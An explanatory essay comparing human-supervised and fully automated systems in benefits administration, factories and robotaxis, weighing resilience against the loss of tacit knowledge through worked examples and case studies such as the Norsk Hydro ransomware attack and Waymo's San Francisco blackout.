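# Human supervision versus full automation in factories, clinics and public administration: resilience and the loss of tacit knowledge

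## What is the difference between a supervised system and a fully automated one?

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did before. The machine may be a robot that welds car bodies in a factory, a program that reads X-rays in a clinic, or software that works out who is entitled to a benefit in a government office. Under full automation, the machine decides and acts, and no person reviews individual cases. In a hybrid system, the machine does part of the work, and a person decides, reviews or can take over. This person is the supervisor, though their job title may be control-room operator, radiologist or caseworker. An override is when the supervisor departs from what the machine recommends or does.

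One common reason organisations keep supervisors is the belief that something will eventually go wrong that a person will handle better than the machine. Some legislators share this belief, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But supervising a machine is different work from doing the task, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that it erodes the skill that makes a supervisor useful. The two questions are therefore whether hybrid systems actually cope better with trouble, and what happens to the practical knowledge of the people who supervise them.

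### One claim, four arrangements

Suppose a hotel cleaner applies for income support in January and correctly declares earnings of €900 a month. The tax office's records show €1,400, which is what she earned in the summer, when the hotel had more work for her.

In one arrangement, a caseworker decides alone. He may notice the mismatch, telephone the hotel and award the benefit, or he may be tired and wrongly refuse it. In a second, a program compares the two figures and recommends a refusal, and the claim waits until the caseworker decides whether to follow the recommendation. In a third, the program itself refuses the claim, and the caseworker has two days to stop the letter before it goes out. In a fourth, the letter goes out at once, and no official looks at the case unless the cleaner appeals.

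Engineers describe such differences as levels of automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up the original scale for remotely controlled underwater vehicles that could do part of a job by themselves. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the widely reprinted version, which has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a complete set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for the person. It always reports what it did at level 7, only when asked at level 8, and only when it sees fit at level 9. At level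 10 it ignores the person altogether.

| Arrangement | Levels | Usual phrase | If the caseworker does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides alone | 1 | none | the claim waits |
| A machine advises, a person decides | 2–5 | human in the loop | the claim waits |
| A machine decides, a person can veto | 6 | human on the loop | the machine's decision takes effect |
| A machine decides alone | 7–10 | human out of the loop | the machine's decision takes effect |

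A single number for the level of automation leaves out a lot, because an office can automate some parts of a task and not others. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore separated four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A benefits office could have software collect every tax record and do all the arithmetic but leave the decision to a caseworker. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000, with some concern, that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected.

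Outside engineering, people more often speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the idea to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises grave actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses also train the system. The plainest definitions come from the weapons debate. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a robot with a human in the loop uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets itself, but an operator can override it. With the human out of the loop, it needs no human input. In public administration, where the action might be sending a refusal letter, the same terms can describe a program that advises, a program that a caseworker can veto and a program that decides alone.

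Writers on civilian systems have used these terms more loosely. The European Commission's expert group on AI, in a text reproduced in *Human Agency and Oversight*, extends "on the loop" to include intervention during the system's design, which differs from a veto on one cleaner's refusal. The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define a human in the loop as someone involved in a particular algorithmic decision, but warn that this definition misleads because people affect such systems in many other ways.

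In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the metaphor with a causal test. They ask whether a decision is still issued if the person contributes nothing. If it isn't, the person is a gate and counts as in the loop, even if the work consists of signing one recommendation after another. If the decision is issued anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is a switch and is on the loop. The boundary falls between levels 5 and 6, one of nine steps on the scale. When the caseworker is off sick, the cleaner's claim waits if he is in the loop, but a refusal goes out if he is on the loop.

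The test applies to one kind of decision at a time. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. Timing also matters. An office may review last month's refusals and adjust the program, which Baum and Laux count as a delayed form of being on the loop. This may well improve next month's decisions, but the refusal of the cleaner's claim had already taken effect, so the office was fully automated for that claim.

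A system that is supervised on paper can also be automated in practice. Human Rights Watch counts some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision is so limited, and cites one defence system whose operator has half a second to override it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a person formally makes under the influence of a system's recommendation. If a caseworker accepts a refusal mainly because the program produced it, the office has in effect automated the decision without changing the software.

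Two conscientious caseworkers may provide different checks on the machine if one reads the case file and forms a view before looking at the recommendation, while the other sees only the program's summary of the file. Baum and Laux treat this difference as a separate dimension from the gate and the switch, because the value of a second opinion often depends on whether the person formed it independently.

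### Reliability, resilience and three kinds of shock

Reliability is how rarely a system fails under the conditions its designers built it for. Resilience is how well it keeps working, adapts and recovers under other conditions.

The systems engineer Woods (2015) sorted the uses of "resilience" into four groups. Some authors mean a return to normal after a trauma. Some mean robustness, the ability to absorb a wider range of disturbances. Others mean the ability of networks to stay adaptable over time. Woods prefers the fourth use, set out in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), which treats resilience as the opposite of brittleness, a rapid collapse of performance once events push a system past its limits. A more robust system has wider limits, but Woods is interested in what happens beyond them. An example is an emergency department after a mass-casualty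 accident, where staff reorganise the work, change priorities and call in new resources. Woods adds that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* defines a resilient system as one that can adjust before a disturbance as well as during and after it.

A fully automated system can be more accurate than a hybrid one in ordinary conditions but less accurate in a crisis. Suppose two offices each handle 10,000 claims a month (the figures are invented). In an ordinary month, the fully automated office gets 99 per cent of claims right. The hybrid office gets 98 per cent right, because its caseworkers sometimes override good decisions. Then a flood closes half the employers in the region, and past earnings no longer indicate present need. Accuracy drops to 60 per cent in the automated office and 90 per cent in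 the hybrid one. The automated office therefore makes 100 fewer mistakes than the hybrid office in an ordinary month, but 3,000 more in the flood month. It makes fewer mistakes overall only if there are more than thirty ordinary months for every flood month.

So a supervisor who makes a system slightly less reliable may still be worth having. That depends on how often shocks come and on whether caseworkers would manage 90 per cent in a flood, which the example only assumes. Engineers can also make a fully automated system more resilient by adding a backup server, or a rule that halts all refusals when the incoming figures look strange.

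Shocks come in at least three kinds, and a supervisor needs something different for each.

In an outage the machine stops, and everybody notices. The office then needs a fallback, a way of doing the work without the machine. This requires enough people with unaided skill, the ability to perform the task without the machine's help. Four caseworkers who can assess claims by hand will not get through a pile that used to occupy forty.

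In a silent error, the machine keeps running but produces wrong results. For example, an update might make the program read weekly wages as monthly ones. Hundreds of people would then look poorer than they are and receive money they would later have to repay, and nobody would complain because they would have no reason to. A supervisor can help only by noticing the error. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or miss what it fails to flag, makes this harder. The EDPS warns that flawed algorithms often produce subtle errors that even well-trained users overlook.

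The third kind of shock is a case or environment that the machine was not built for, such as the flood or, on a smaller scale, the cleaner's two incomes. According to the EDPS, a well-designed benefits system would detect conflicting income records or undocumented hardship and pass the claim to a person, but the EDPS considers it a mistake to assume that systems will do this. A program with no mechanism for handing over a case may compute a high uncertainty and continue anyway. It then mishandles the unfamiliar case without alerting the supervisor who could have resolved it.

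### What the supervisor knows

Much of what an experienced caseworker would use in a flood is not in the manual. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how. Tacit knowledge in this sense is practical knowledge that a person gains by doing the work and cannot fully put into words or rules. A caseworker may sense from the way a form reads that somebody else filled it in for the claimant, without being able to say why.

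The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), separated knowledge that people merely have not written down from knowledge that they cannot write down. A caseworker may know that one hotel always reports its wages a month late. This could be recorded in a sentence, but no one ever asked. Other knowledge is physical, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Science might describe it, but a rider cannot learn to ride from the description. Collins thought the hardest knowledge to make explicit was the kind people have through living in a society. For example, whether two people who share a flat are a couple, which can decide a benefit claim, depends on customs that differ between places and keep changing.

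An organisation can save the fact about the hotel by interviewing the caseworker before he retires, but an interview won't preserve his feel for a household. Somebody has to acquire that by handling cases, preferably beside people who already have it. Machines can still capture some tacit knowledge, since a program trained on thousands of past decisions can reproduce a pattern that no caseworker ever put into words.

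Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person once had. *Deskilling, Upskilling, and Reskilling* describes it as an unintended consequence of automation, in which workers lose skills that their daily work would otherwise have maintained. A caseworker who calculated entitlements by hand for ten years and then spent five years approving a program's calculations may no longer be able to do them himself.

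Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine does the work through which people learn it. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, gives a medical example. Doctors form "illness scripts", organised memories of how a disease tends to present, by working out for themselves what distinguishes one unfamiliar case from another. If an AI system does this for a trainee every time, the trainee may never form the script. Greengrass also warns of mis-skilling, in which the trainee absorbs the machine's errors. Through never-skilling, an office can lose a skill entirely even if no employee gets worse at anything, because the people who had the skill retire and their successors never learned it. Refresher practice would not help such an office, which has to train people from the beginning.

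Discretion is the freedom an official or professional has to choose among lawful or acceptable courses of action in a particular case, not a skill. A caseworker who may accept a late claim because the claimant was in hospital has discretion. If the software rejects every late form and allows no exceptions, he has none, however good his judgement. An official can also keep every formal power to depart from the machine's decision but no longer know when to use it.

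### The system and the job

"Supervision is more resilient" can mean that a hybrid system copes better with shocks than a fully automated one, or that supervisors have safer jobs than the people whose work the machine takes over. Either claim may be true without the other. An office that replaces forty caseworkers with a program and four supervisors might withstand every shock, but thirty-six people would still have lost their jobs. Or a law might require a human signature on every refusal, which protects the signer's job even if he never changes a decision. Crootof and colleagues list resilience as only one of the roles a human in the loop can have, alongside others such as correcting errors, preserving dignity and providing accountability, so the mere presence of a supervisor is poor evidence that a system is resilient. Hiring figures might show that the signer's job is safe, but not whether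 a claimant gets her money.

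## How could a human supervisor make a system more resilient?

A caseworker who reviews a program's decisions on claims makes the office more resilient only if he sometimes does something the program wouldn't have done, and is right often enough when he does. This could happen in roughly four ways. He may make different mistakes from the program, know something it has no record of, notice that the rule it applies makes no sense for a particular claimant, or invent a way of working when nobody has a plan. Each depends on conditions that an office can easily fail to meet.

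### Different mistakes

When a program misjudges a claim, a caseworker who reads the same file can reach the right answer, notice the difference and change the decision. He needn't be more accurate than the program overall. A person who gets 90 per cent of claims right can improve on a program that gets 95 per cent right if he makes his mistakes on different claims and somebody can tell which answer is right when the two disagree.

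The second condition is harder to meet. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared committees of people with AI models on the same questions, which covered topics such as deception and bias in AI systems. The people scored 62.5 per cent and the AI 65.3 per cent. On 12.7 per cent of all items the people were right and the model Sonnet was wrong, which is over a third of the model's errors. Errors correlated at 0.41 between a person and a model, and at 0.60 between two models from different companies. Always picking the correct answer when either the people or the AI had it would have scored 78 or 79 per cent. But practical methods of choosing barely beat the better of the two, and showing people the AI's help changed their accuracy by only a few points, sometimes downwards.

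People seem to make somewhat different mistakes from machines, but an organisation may struggle to benefit from the difference. At least one has done so outside the laboratory. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, often departed from risk scores that a software fault had distorted.

### Information the machine lacks

The caseworker who telephones the hotel learns that the cleaner's summer hours have ended. The program has only the tax record and cannot work out the cleaner's January wage from it. The caseworker helps if the missing fact exists, he has time to find it, and the office hasn't already given it to the program. Once the hotel sends its payroll directly to the benefits office, the call no longer adds anything.

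Some information is harder to give to an automated system. For the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues interviewed airline pilots and tower controllers about how they keep routine flights safe. Much of what the pilots and controllers did to anticipate, monitor and respond drew on experience, and the team found no existing method for recording it systematically.

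Extra information can also make a decision worse. If the caseworker reads the tax record and then a recommendation the program based on it, he may count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting loss. Each source of information has a precision, which is higher when its errors are smaller. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's information, τ_A that of the machine's, and T their sum. The machine alone has an expected loss of 1/(τ₀ + τ_A). A person who wrongly treats the machine's advice as independent has an expected loss of 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where λ measures the overlap between the person's information and the machine's.

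If τ₀ = 1, τ_H = 1 and τ_A = 4, the machine's information is much better than the person's. The loss is 0.20 with the machine alone and 0.167 + 0.222λ when the person uses its advice. The person improves on the machine only if λ is below 0.15, so with a good machine, a little double counting is enough to cancel what the person adds.

### Rules that do not fit

A program can apply a rule correctly and still get the wrong result. If entitlement to a benefit depends on the last six months' earnings, the program will refuse a waiter whose restaurant flooded yesterday. A caseworker who knows that the benefit exists for people with no income now can see that refusing the waiter defeats the rule's purpose.

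The safety researchers Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, think people depart from procedure all the time. They distinguish work as imagined, which is how designers and managers suppose people do a job, from work as done. They cite evidence that departing from procedure can be safer than following it, particularly in unusual situations. American aviation law lets a pilot deviate from the flight rules in an emergency that needs immediate action, as far as the emergency requires. Flights often deviate from published procedures in ordinary conditions too. Holbrook and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, in which only 12.4 per cent fully kept to the height and path of the published arrival route.

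That figure is weaker support than it looks because it doesn't measure how many of the departures were improvements. Some crews may have been avoiding storms, but Holbrook and colleagues don't determine the reasons. An override of this kind helps only if the supervisor has the discretion to make it and understands what the rule is for. A supervisor who merely dislikes the rule or the claimant will also feel that the rule doesn't fit the case.

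### Improvising when the plan runs out

Woods calls a system's ability to stretch beyond its limits graceful extensibility. His theory holds that every system has limits, because its resources are finite and the world changes, and that events will sooner or later exceed them. The danger is then saturation, the point at which current demands have used up the system's whole capacity to respond. A system close to saturation may seem to work normally, but the next problem can make it fail.

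Claims in the flooded region triple within a week. An experienced team leader sees on the second day that her staff will run out of hours by the fourth. She takes measures that aren't in the manual: she suspends routine renewals, borrows six people from the housing department and pays every claimant from the flooded streets a flat sum, leaving exact entitlements to be worked out later. Staff at the aluminium company Norsk Hydro did something comparable when a cyberattack in 2019 forced plants back to manual work.

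Improvisation of this sort takes spare people, the skill to work unaided, authority over money and staff, and good timing. Woods describes three ways it breaks down. An organisation can respond too slowly and exhaust itself as problems cascade. Its groups can work at cross-purposes, as when one office clears its backlog by sending every doubtful claim to another. Or it can cling to an approach that no longer works. A supervisor may notice that the approach is outdated, but could equally be the person clinging to it.

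Hollnagel (2020), in *How to Measure and Manage Systemic Potentials*, lists four abilities behind resilient performance: to respond, to monitor, to learn and to anticipate. He attributes them to the organisation, not to any one person in it. For example, a caseworker who corrects a program's error in a claim has responded to it, but if he has no way to tell the programmers, the office doesn't learn from the error and the program will repeat it.

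Woods observes that because staff quietly fill the gaps in a system, managers can miss the need for spare capacity and cut it. Aviation's accident statistics also leave out people's successes. Investigators have linked human error to as many as 80 per cent of accidents, which makes removing the pilot sound attractive. But according to Holbrook and colleagues, crews also have to deal with aircraft malfunctions on 20 per cent of flights, nearly always without trouble, and hardly anyone collects data on these successes. They are a good reason not to count only accidents, but they don't yet justify keeping pilots, since nobody knows how many of those malfunctions a fully automated aircraft would have handled.

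### Normal days and shocks

The earlier flood example assumed that caseworkers would do better in a crisis. A more detailed example, also with invented figures, shows what that advantage depends on.

The program gets 1 per cent of cases wrong. A supervisor reviews every case and catches 80 per cent of the errors, but wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the correct outputs. Out of 10,000 decisions, the supervisor corrects 80 of the program's 100 errors but overrides 198 of the 9,900 decisions that were right. The office ends up with 218 errors, or 2.18 per cent, more than twice as many as the program would have made alone.

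Then a shock raises the program's error rate to 30 per cent. The supervisor corrects 2,400 of the 3,000 wrong decisions but wrongly changes 140 of the 7,000 right ones. That leaves 740 errors, or 7.4 per cent.

Supervision therefore raises the error rate by 1.18 percentage points on a normal day and lowers it by 22.6 points in a shock. If s is the share of time taken up by shocks, supervision is better overall when 22.6s is greater than 1.18(1 − s). This happens when s is above about 5 per cent, or eighteen days a year, assuming that all errors are equally serious. Each row of the table changes one thing in the example.

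| Change | Errors on a normal day | Errors in a shock | Supervision wins if shocks fill more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18% | 7.4% | 5% of the time |
| Supervisor catches every error | 1.98% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| Supervisor wrongly overrides 1%, not 2% | 1.19% | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| Supervisor catches only 40% of errors in a shock | 2.18% | 19.4% | 10% |
| In a shock, three quarters of cases go out unreviewed | 2.18% | 24.4% | 17% |
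| An error in a shock costs five times as much | 2.18% | 7.4% | 1% |

Halving the number of good decisions a supervisor wrongly overrides helps more than catching every error. On a normal day the system makes 99 good decisions for every bad one, so a supervisor who can leave good decisions alone is more useful than one who is better at spotting bad ones.

An office could also review cases only during shocks, which would give error rates of 1 per cent on normal days and 7.4 per cent in a crisis. In theory, this is better than both arrangements. But somebody has to notice that the shock has begun, which is difficult if the errors are silent, and supervisors who seldom review cases may lose the skill to do so.

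### When the supervisor fails too

The 80 per cent is the most doubtful figure in the example, because it depends on the supervisor catching as large a share of errors in the shock as on a normal day. The events that mislead a machine may also mislead a person. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) compares the forecasting errors of people and language models and finds that the errors are correlated, quite strongly on a set of forecasting questions and more modestly on a set of social-science studies. Prompting the models to think against the human view or to rely on different information didn't reliably make the errors more independent.

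Automation bias has the same effect as a shared blind spot. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, review research from several fields and conclude that people often approve AI output without checking it because it is fluent and sounds confident. A caseworker who approves everything never wrongly overrides the system, so he looks better than his more sceptical colleague on normal days, but he approves all 3,000 errors in the shock.

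Sometimes a person has no realistic chance to intervene. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) generally argue for combining machines with human judgement, but they leave balancing the load on a power grid to full automation because it happens within milliseconds. They add that stress and too much information degrade human decisions in a crisis, which is when a supervisor is supposed to be most useful. Hollnagel and Dekker think the pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes stood little chance, since nobody had told them about the software that pushed the aircraft into a dive.

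A supervisor can also have too many cases. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm the choice. That evening the requests came in faster than the workers could answer them, and cars stood still while they waited. The county transportation authority counted more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis (SFCTA, 2026). Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

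At a hearing the following March, the company said it had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). That is about 43 cars each, even if all 70 were on shift. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software fault in the cars. On an ordinary day, requests arrive one at a time from different places, and a small team can keep up. In a blackout, hundreds of cars send the same request at once. If an organisation staffs only for ordinary days, its supervisors will be overwhelmed in the kind of event they were kept on to handle.

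After its robotaxis stalled during a power outage in San Francisco, Waymo made them less reliant on human help. The company can now tell the whole fleet about an outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). If this works, removing a human check will have made the service more resilient to blackouts. But people still had to move some of the stalled cars. According to Waymo figures reported by KQED, the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars, and first responders moved two themselves.

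### Resilience without a reviewer

Defenders of full automation can also argue that an organisation could get the same resilience without anyone reviewing cases, by adding a second, different model as a check, a safe way to shut down, or spare capacity.

A second model can examine every case without fatigue affecting its work, and needs only more computers if claims triple. Its weakness is again correlated failure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to share errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although at least one of the fifteen was right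 on 98.4 per cent.

A different kind of check may work better than adding another similar model. Sharma and Pursiainen point to international guidance on surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that use no AI. In a benefits office, this could be a simple rule that stops the program if refusals double overnight. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests a model by giving it both a claim and its exact opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and nobody has to know which one to detect the error. This exposes some errors that two models share and that comparing their answers would miss.

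Safe shutdown works well where stopping does no harm, as with a robot arm that can freeze in place. But a car that freezes in a traffic lane creates a new hazard, and Waymo eventually directed its fleet to pull over and park. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam might have meant moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car separately. A benefits office would have to decide what to stop, since halting refusals protects claimants but halting payments may leave them without food.

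Spare capacity, such as a backup server, does nothing about a silent error if the backup runs the same faulty program.

These measures mostly deal with trouble that somebody foresaw. An organisation still needs people who can notice that a rule has stopped serving its purpose or borrow staff from the housing department, but they don't have to review individual cases. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend such an arrangement for crises. They call it "human-in-command", meaning that people set the goals, limits and thresholds within which the machine works. After the flood, a small team watching the totals could correct thousands of claims with one change to the earnings rule, far faster than forty caseworkers correcting them one at a time. But the team would probably never hear of the hotel cleaner, because a single wrongful refusal leaves the totals looking normal.

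## What happens in factories when automation fails or production changes?

Factory automation can stop, or it can keep running but no longer suit what the factory has to make. Some of the best-documented stoppages were caused by cyberattacks, because the companies had to explain them to customers and shareholders.

### Norsk Hydro, 2019

Late on 18 March 2019, an operator at one of the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro's extrusion plants, where machines push aluminium through a shaped die, found a ransom note on a desktop computer. Attackers had released ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. A few hours later the company shut down more than 23,000 PCs and 3,000 servers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). Nobody could use a printer, so managers wrote warning notices by hand. Hydro refused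 to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups.

The attack hit some divisions much harder than others. On the first day, Hydro reported stoppages at several extrusion and rolling plants because staff could not connect to the production systems. The later figures in the table come from Hydro (2019) and Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28*.

| Part of the company | 19 March | 26 March | 28 March |
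|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | normal | normal | normal |
| Bauxite and alumina | normal | normal | normal |
| Primary metal | normal, with more manual work | normal, with more manual work | normal, with more manual work |
| Rolled products | some plants stopped | normal, with more manual work | normal, with more manual work |
| Extruded products, three main units | some plants stopped | 70–80% of normal output | 80–85% |
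| Extruded products, building systems | some plants stopped | almost at a standstill | 40–50% |

Norsk Hydro's rolling operations were running mostly as normal within two days of the cyberattack (Solsvik, 2019, *Norsk Hydro Unit Begins Operating at 50% of Capacity After Cyber Attack*). The hydropower plants escaped the attack because Norwegian rules require them to keep their systems separate from the company network, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*. Most of the factories' production machinery didn't depend directly on that network either, so production could continue for a while.

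They lacked information. Extrusion plants make products for particular customers, and staff had lost access to the order books and customer lists. A competitor told Argus Media that Hydro was still producing metal in Europe but couldn't ship it without purchase order numbers and delivery addresses. One plant, at Lichtervelde in Belgium, where the sales manager distrusted the IT system and printed all the orders every Monday morning, worked more or less normally throughout. Elsewhere, people searched wastepaper baskets for printouts.

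After hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware, some retired employees who knew the old paper system came back to help, Briggs writes in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*. Microsoft, which assisted in the recovery, published the article. Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communication, told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that retirees also offered their knowledge of the machinery. Hydro had automated some machines so thoroughly that nobody on the current staff had ever run them by hand. Some newspapers credited pensioners with saving the company. Molland didn't go that far, but he thought some factories had removed "a few too many buttons" and that it made sense to put some manual controls back.

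This is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. In 2019 Hydro could rely on the previous generation of workers for the skill, but if the same attack happened twenty years later, there might be nobody left who had it.

The manual work was slow and expensive. Molland recalls that most of the group had to work as if it had no computers for six to eight weeks, whereas Idaho National Laboratory says manual work lasted three to four weeks and full recovery took more than a year. Hydro estimated that the first full week cost NOK 300–350 million, mostly from lost sales and margins in extrusion. It put the total at about NOK 800 million and describes the workarounds that kept its other divisions running as "work-intensive".

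Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, credit manual operation and offline documents with limiting the damage. They recommend that companies train staff to work without IT and rehearse losing control of the machinery. The ring binder at Lichtervelde strongly supports their point about offline documents. It contained only a list of orders and no tacit knowledge, but it helped the plant as much as any skill could have.

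The ransomware attack on Hydro is good evidence that people can take over in an outage, but much weaker evidence that they can catch a machine's mistakes. Everyone knew the computers had stopped, and the ransom notes made the cause clear. Staff did not have to recognise that a plausible instruction from a working system was wrong.

The only silent problem in this case, the attackers' initial intrusion, went unresolved for three months. In December 2018, an employee opened an infected attachment from a trusted customer. Antivirus software found the malicious program a few days later, but the attackers already had a foothold, which they kept until March. Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory later counted 105 signs that staff had a relatively good chance of noticing beforehand, but they compiled the list in hindsight, knowing what to look for. Spotting an intruder is also a different job from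 noticing that a furnace controller has drifted.

The attack also provides no comparison between a hybrid system and a fully automated one. Hydro's separate networks and independent backups did much to protect it, and a factory without operators could have both.

### Two stoppages in 2025

The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) had no comparable way to keep its lines moving. The company said in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), dated 2 September, that it had shut down its own systems to limit an attack, and that this had severely disrupted production. Hallam (2025) reports in *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* that JLR's British factories, which normally build about 1,000 cars a day, stopped for more than a month and that many employees had to stay at home.

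JLR restarted in stages. JLR (2025) announced in October that engine and battery production would restart first, along with the stamping, body and paint shops and the logistics centre that supplies parts to its factories worldwide. Car assembly in Slovakia and at Solihull in England was to follow within days. Production was back to normal by mid-November. People did provide a fallback in the accounts department, where staff used a manual system to pay suppliers' outstanding invoices until the automated one returned.

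For July to September, JLR (2025) reported £196 million in costs related to the attack and a loss of £485 million before tax and exceptional items. American tariffs and the planned end of older Jaguar models also contributed to the loss. Revenue in the next quarter was 39 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to JLR (2026), partly because the company needed time to distribute cars again. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a body funded by the insurance industry, estimated that the attack affected more than 5,000 organisations and cost the British economy £1.9 billion, mostly through lost output at JLR and its suppliers.

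Asahi, Japan's largest brewer, suffered a ransomware attack on 29 September 2025. The attack didn't affect its factories' production systems, but Asahi stopped brewing because it couldn't process orders or shipments, according to the BBC's *Asahi restarts beer production after cyber-attack*. All six breweries soon reopened at reduced capacity, at first making only the best-selling beer, Super Dry. Staff took orders in person, by telephone and by fax.

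It is hard to say how well this worked. An Asahi spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2025) in November that shipments were at 10 per cent of normal, but Just Drinks' *Asahi sets systems recovery timeline* gives October beer revenue as more than 90 per cent of the previous year's, with soft-drink sales down by around 40 per cent. The two beer figures are hard to reconcile unless they cover different products or periods. Staff were still processing orders by hand in late November. Asahi Group Holdings says in *Investigation Results and Future Measures on Cyberattack Data Exposure* (2025) that it spent about two months containing the attack, restoring systems and improving security, and promises to redesign its backups and emergency plans.

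These cases don't show which of the three companies had the most skilled workers, because the companies made different products and shut down different systems. A brewery can fall back on one beer, while a car factory needs thousands of different parts to arrive in the right order. The Drive's *Here's Why the JLR Cyberattack Is Taking Forever to Fix* (2025) attributes the car business's vulnerability to how deeply networked it is. At Hydro and Asahi, much of the machinery could run, but missing order data held it up. Having more people who can operate a machine by hand won't help if the factory's staff don't know what to make or where to send it.

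### Changing the product

After an outage, workers can go back to an older way of doing the job. A new product may not have one, and engineers have to decide what to automate before anyone has much experience making it.

Tesla planned to build its Model 3 on a highly automated line and to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017, but it reached that rate six months late. In its shareholder letter for the first quarter of 2018, Tesla said it had temporarily gone back to manual or partly automated work in some of its battery production, in part of the system that moved materials around the factory, and in two steps of final assembly. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote on Twitter that April that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that "humans are underrated".

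One of Musk's examples was a robot that placed fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. Machines are bad at picking up fluffy material, and this one kept failing. Engineers then tested cars without the mats, found no noticeable difference in noise, and removed both the mats and the robot. A person could have picked up the mats more easily, but it was better to ask whether the car needed them. Someone who understood what the mats were for might have kept Tesla from automating the step.

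In June 2018 Tesla put up an additional, simpler assembly line in a large tent beside the factory. Tesla made 5,031 Model 3s in the last week of that month. Manual work may have helped, but it's unclear how much, because Tesla was also fixing the original line and expected it to reach 5,000 a week without the tent. The company also planned to return to full automation once it worked. The people Tesla brought in mostly replaced machines, so the episode is better evidence for keeping people in a new production process than for having them supervise an automated one.

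Toyota has tried having workers master a job by hand before engineers automate it. Mitsuru Kawai, who joined the company as a trainee in the 1960s and rose to its top management, introduced manual lines for this purpose. Bloomberg described them in *'Gods' Make Comeback at Toyota as Humans Steal Jobs From Robots* (2014). At the Honsha plant, workers forged crankshafts by hand, a job that machines usually did. Kawai reasoned that a machine only repeats the same task, and somebody has to know the work well enough to improve how the machine does it.

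A worker who has hammered hot metal may notice that a step wastes material or that two operations could be combined. Engineers can then build the improvement into the automated line. Workers on Toyota's manual lines preserve tacit knowledge by using it, whereas the mill operators whom the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff studied in the 1980s moved from the machinery into control rooms. New employees can also learn on the manual lines what they could not see on an automated line.

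Bloomberg reported that lessons from manual work at Toyota had helped cut material waste in crankshaft production by about 10 per cent and shorten the production line by 96 per cent in three years. These are the company's own results for one process. Toyota had no comparison plant where engineers tried to improve the line without the manual stage, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from working by hand and how much from giving good engineers time to redesign the line.

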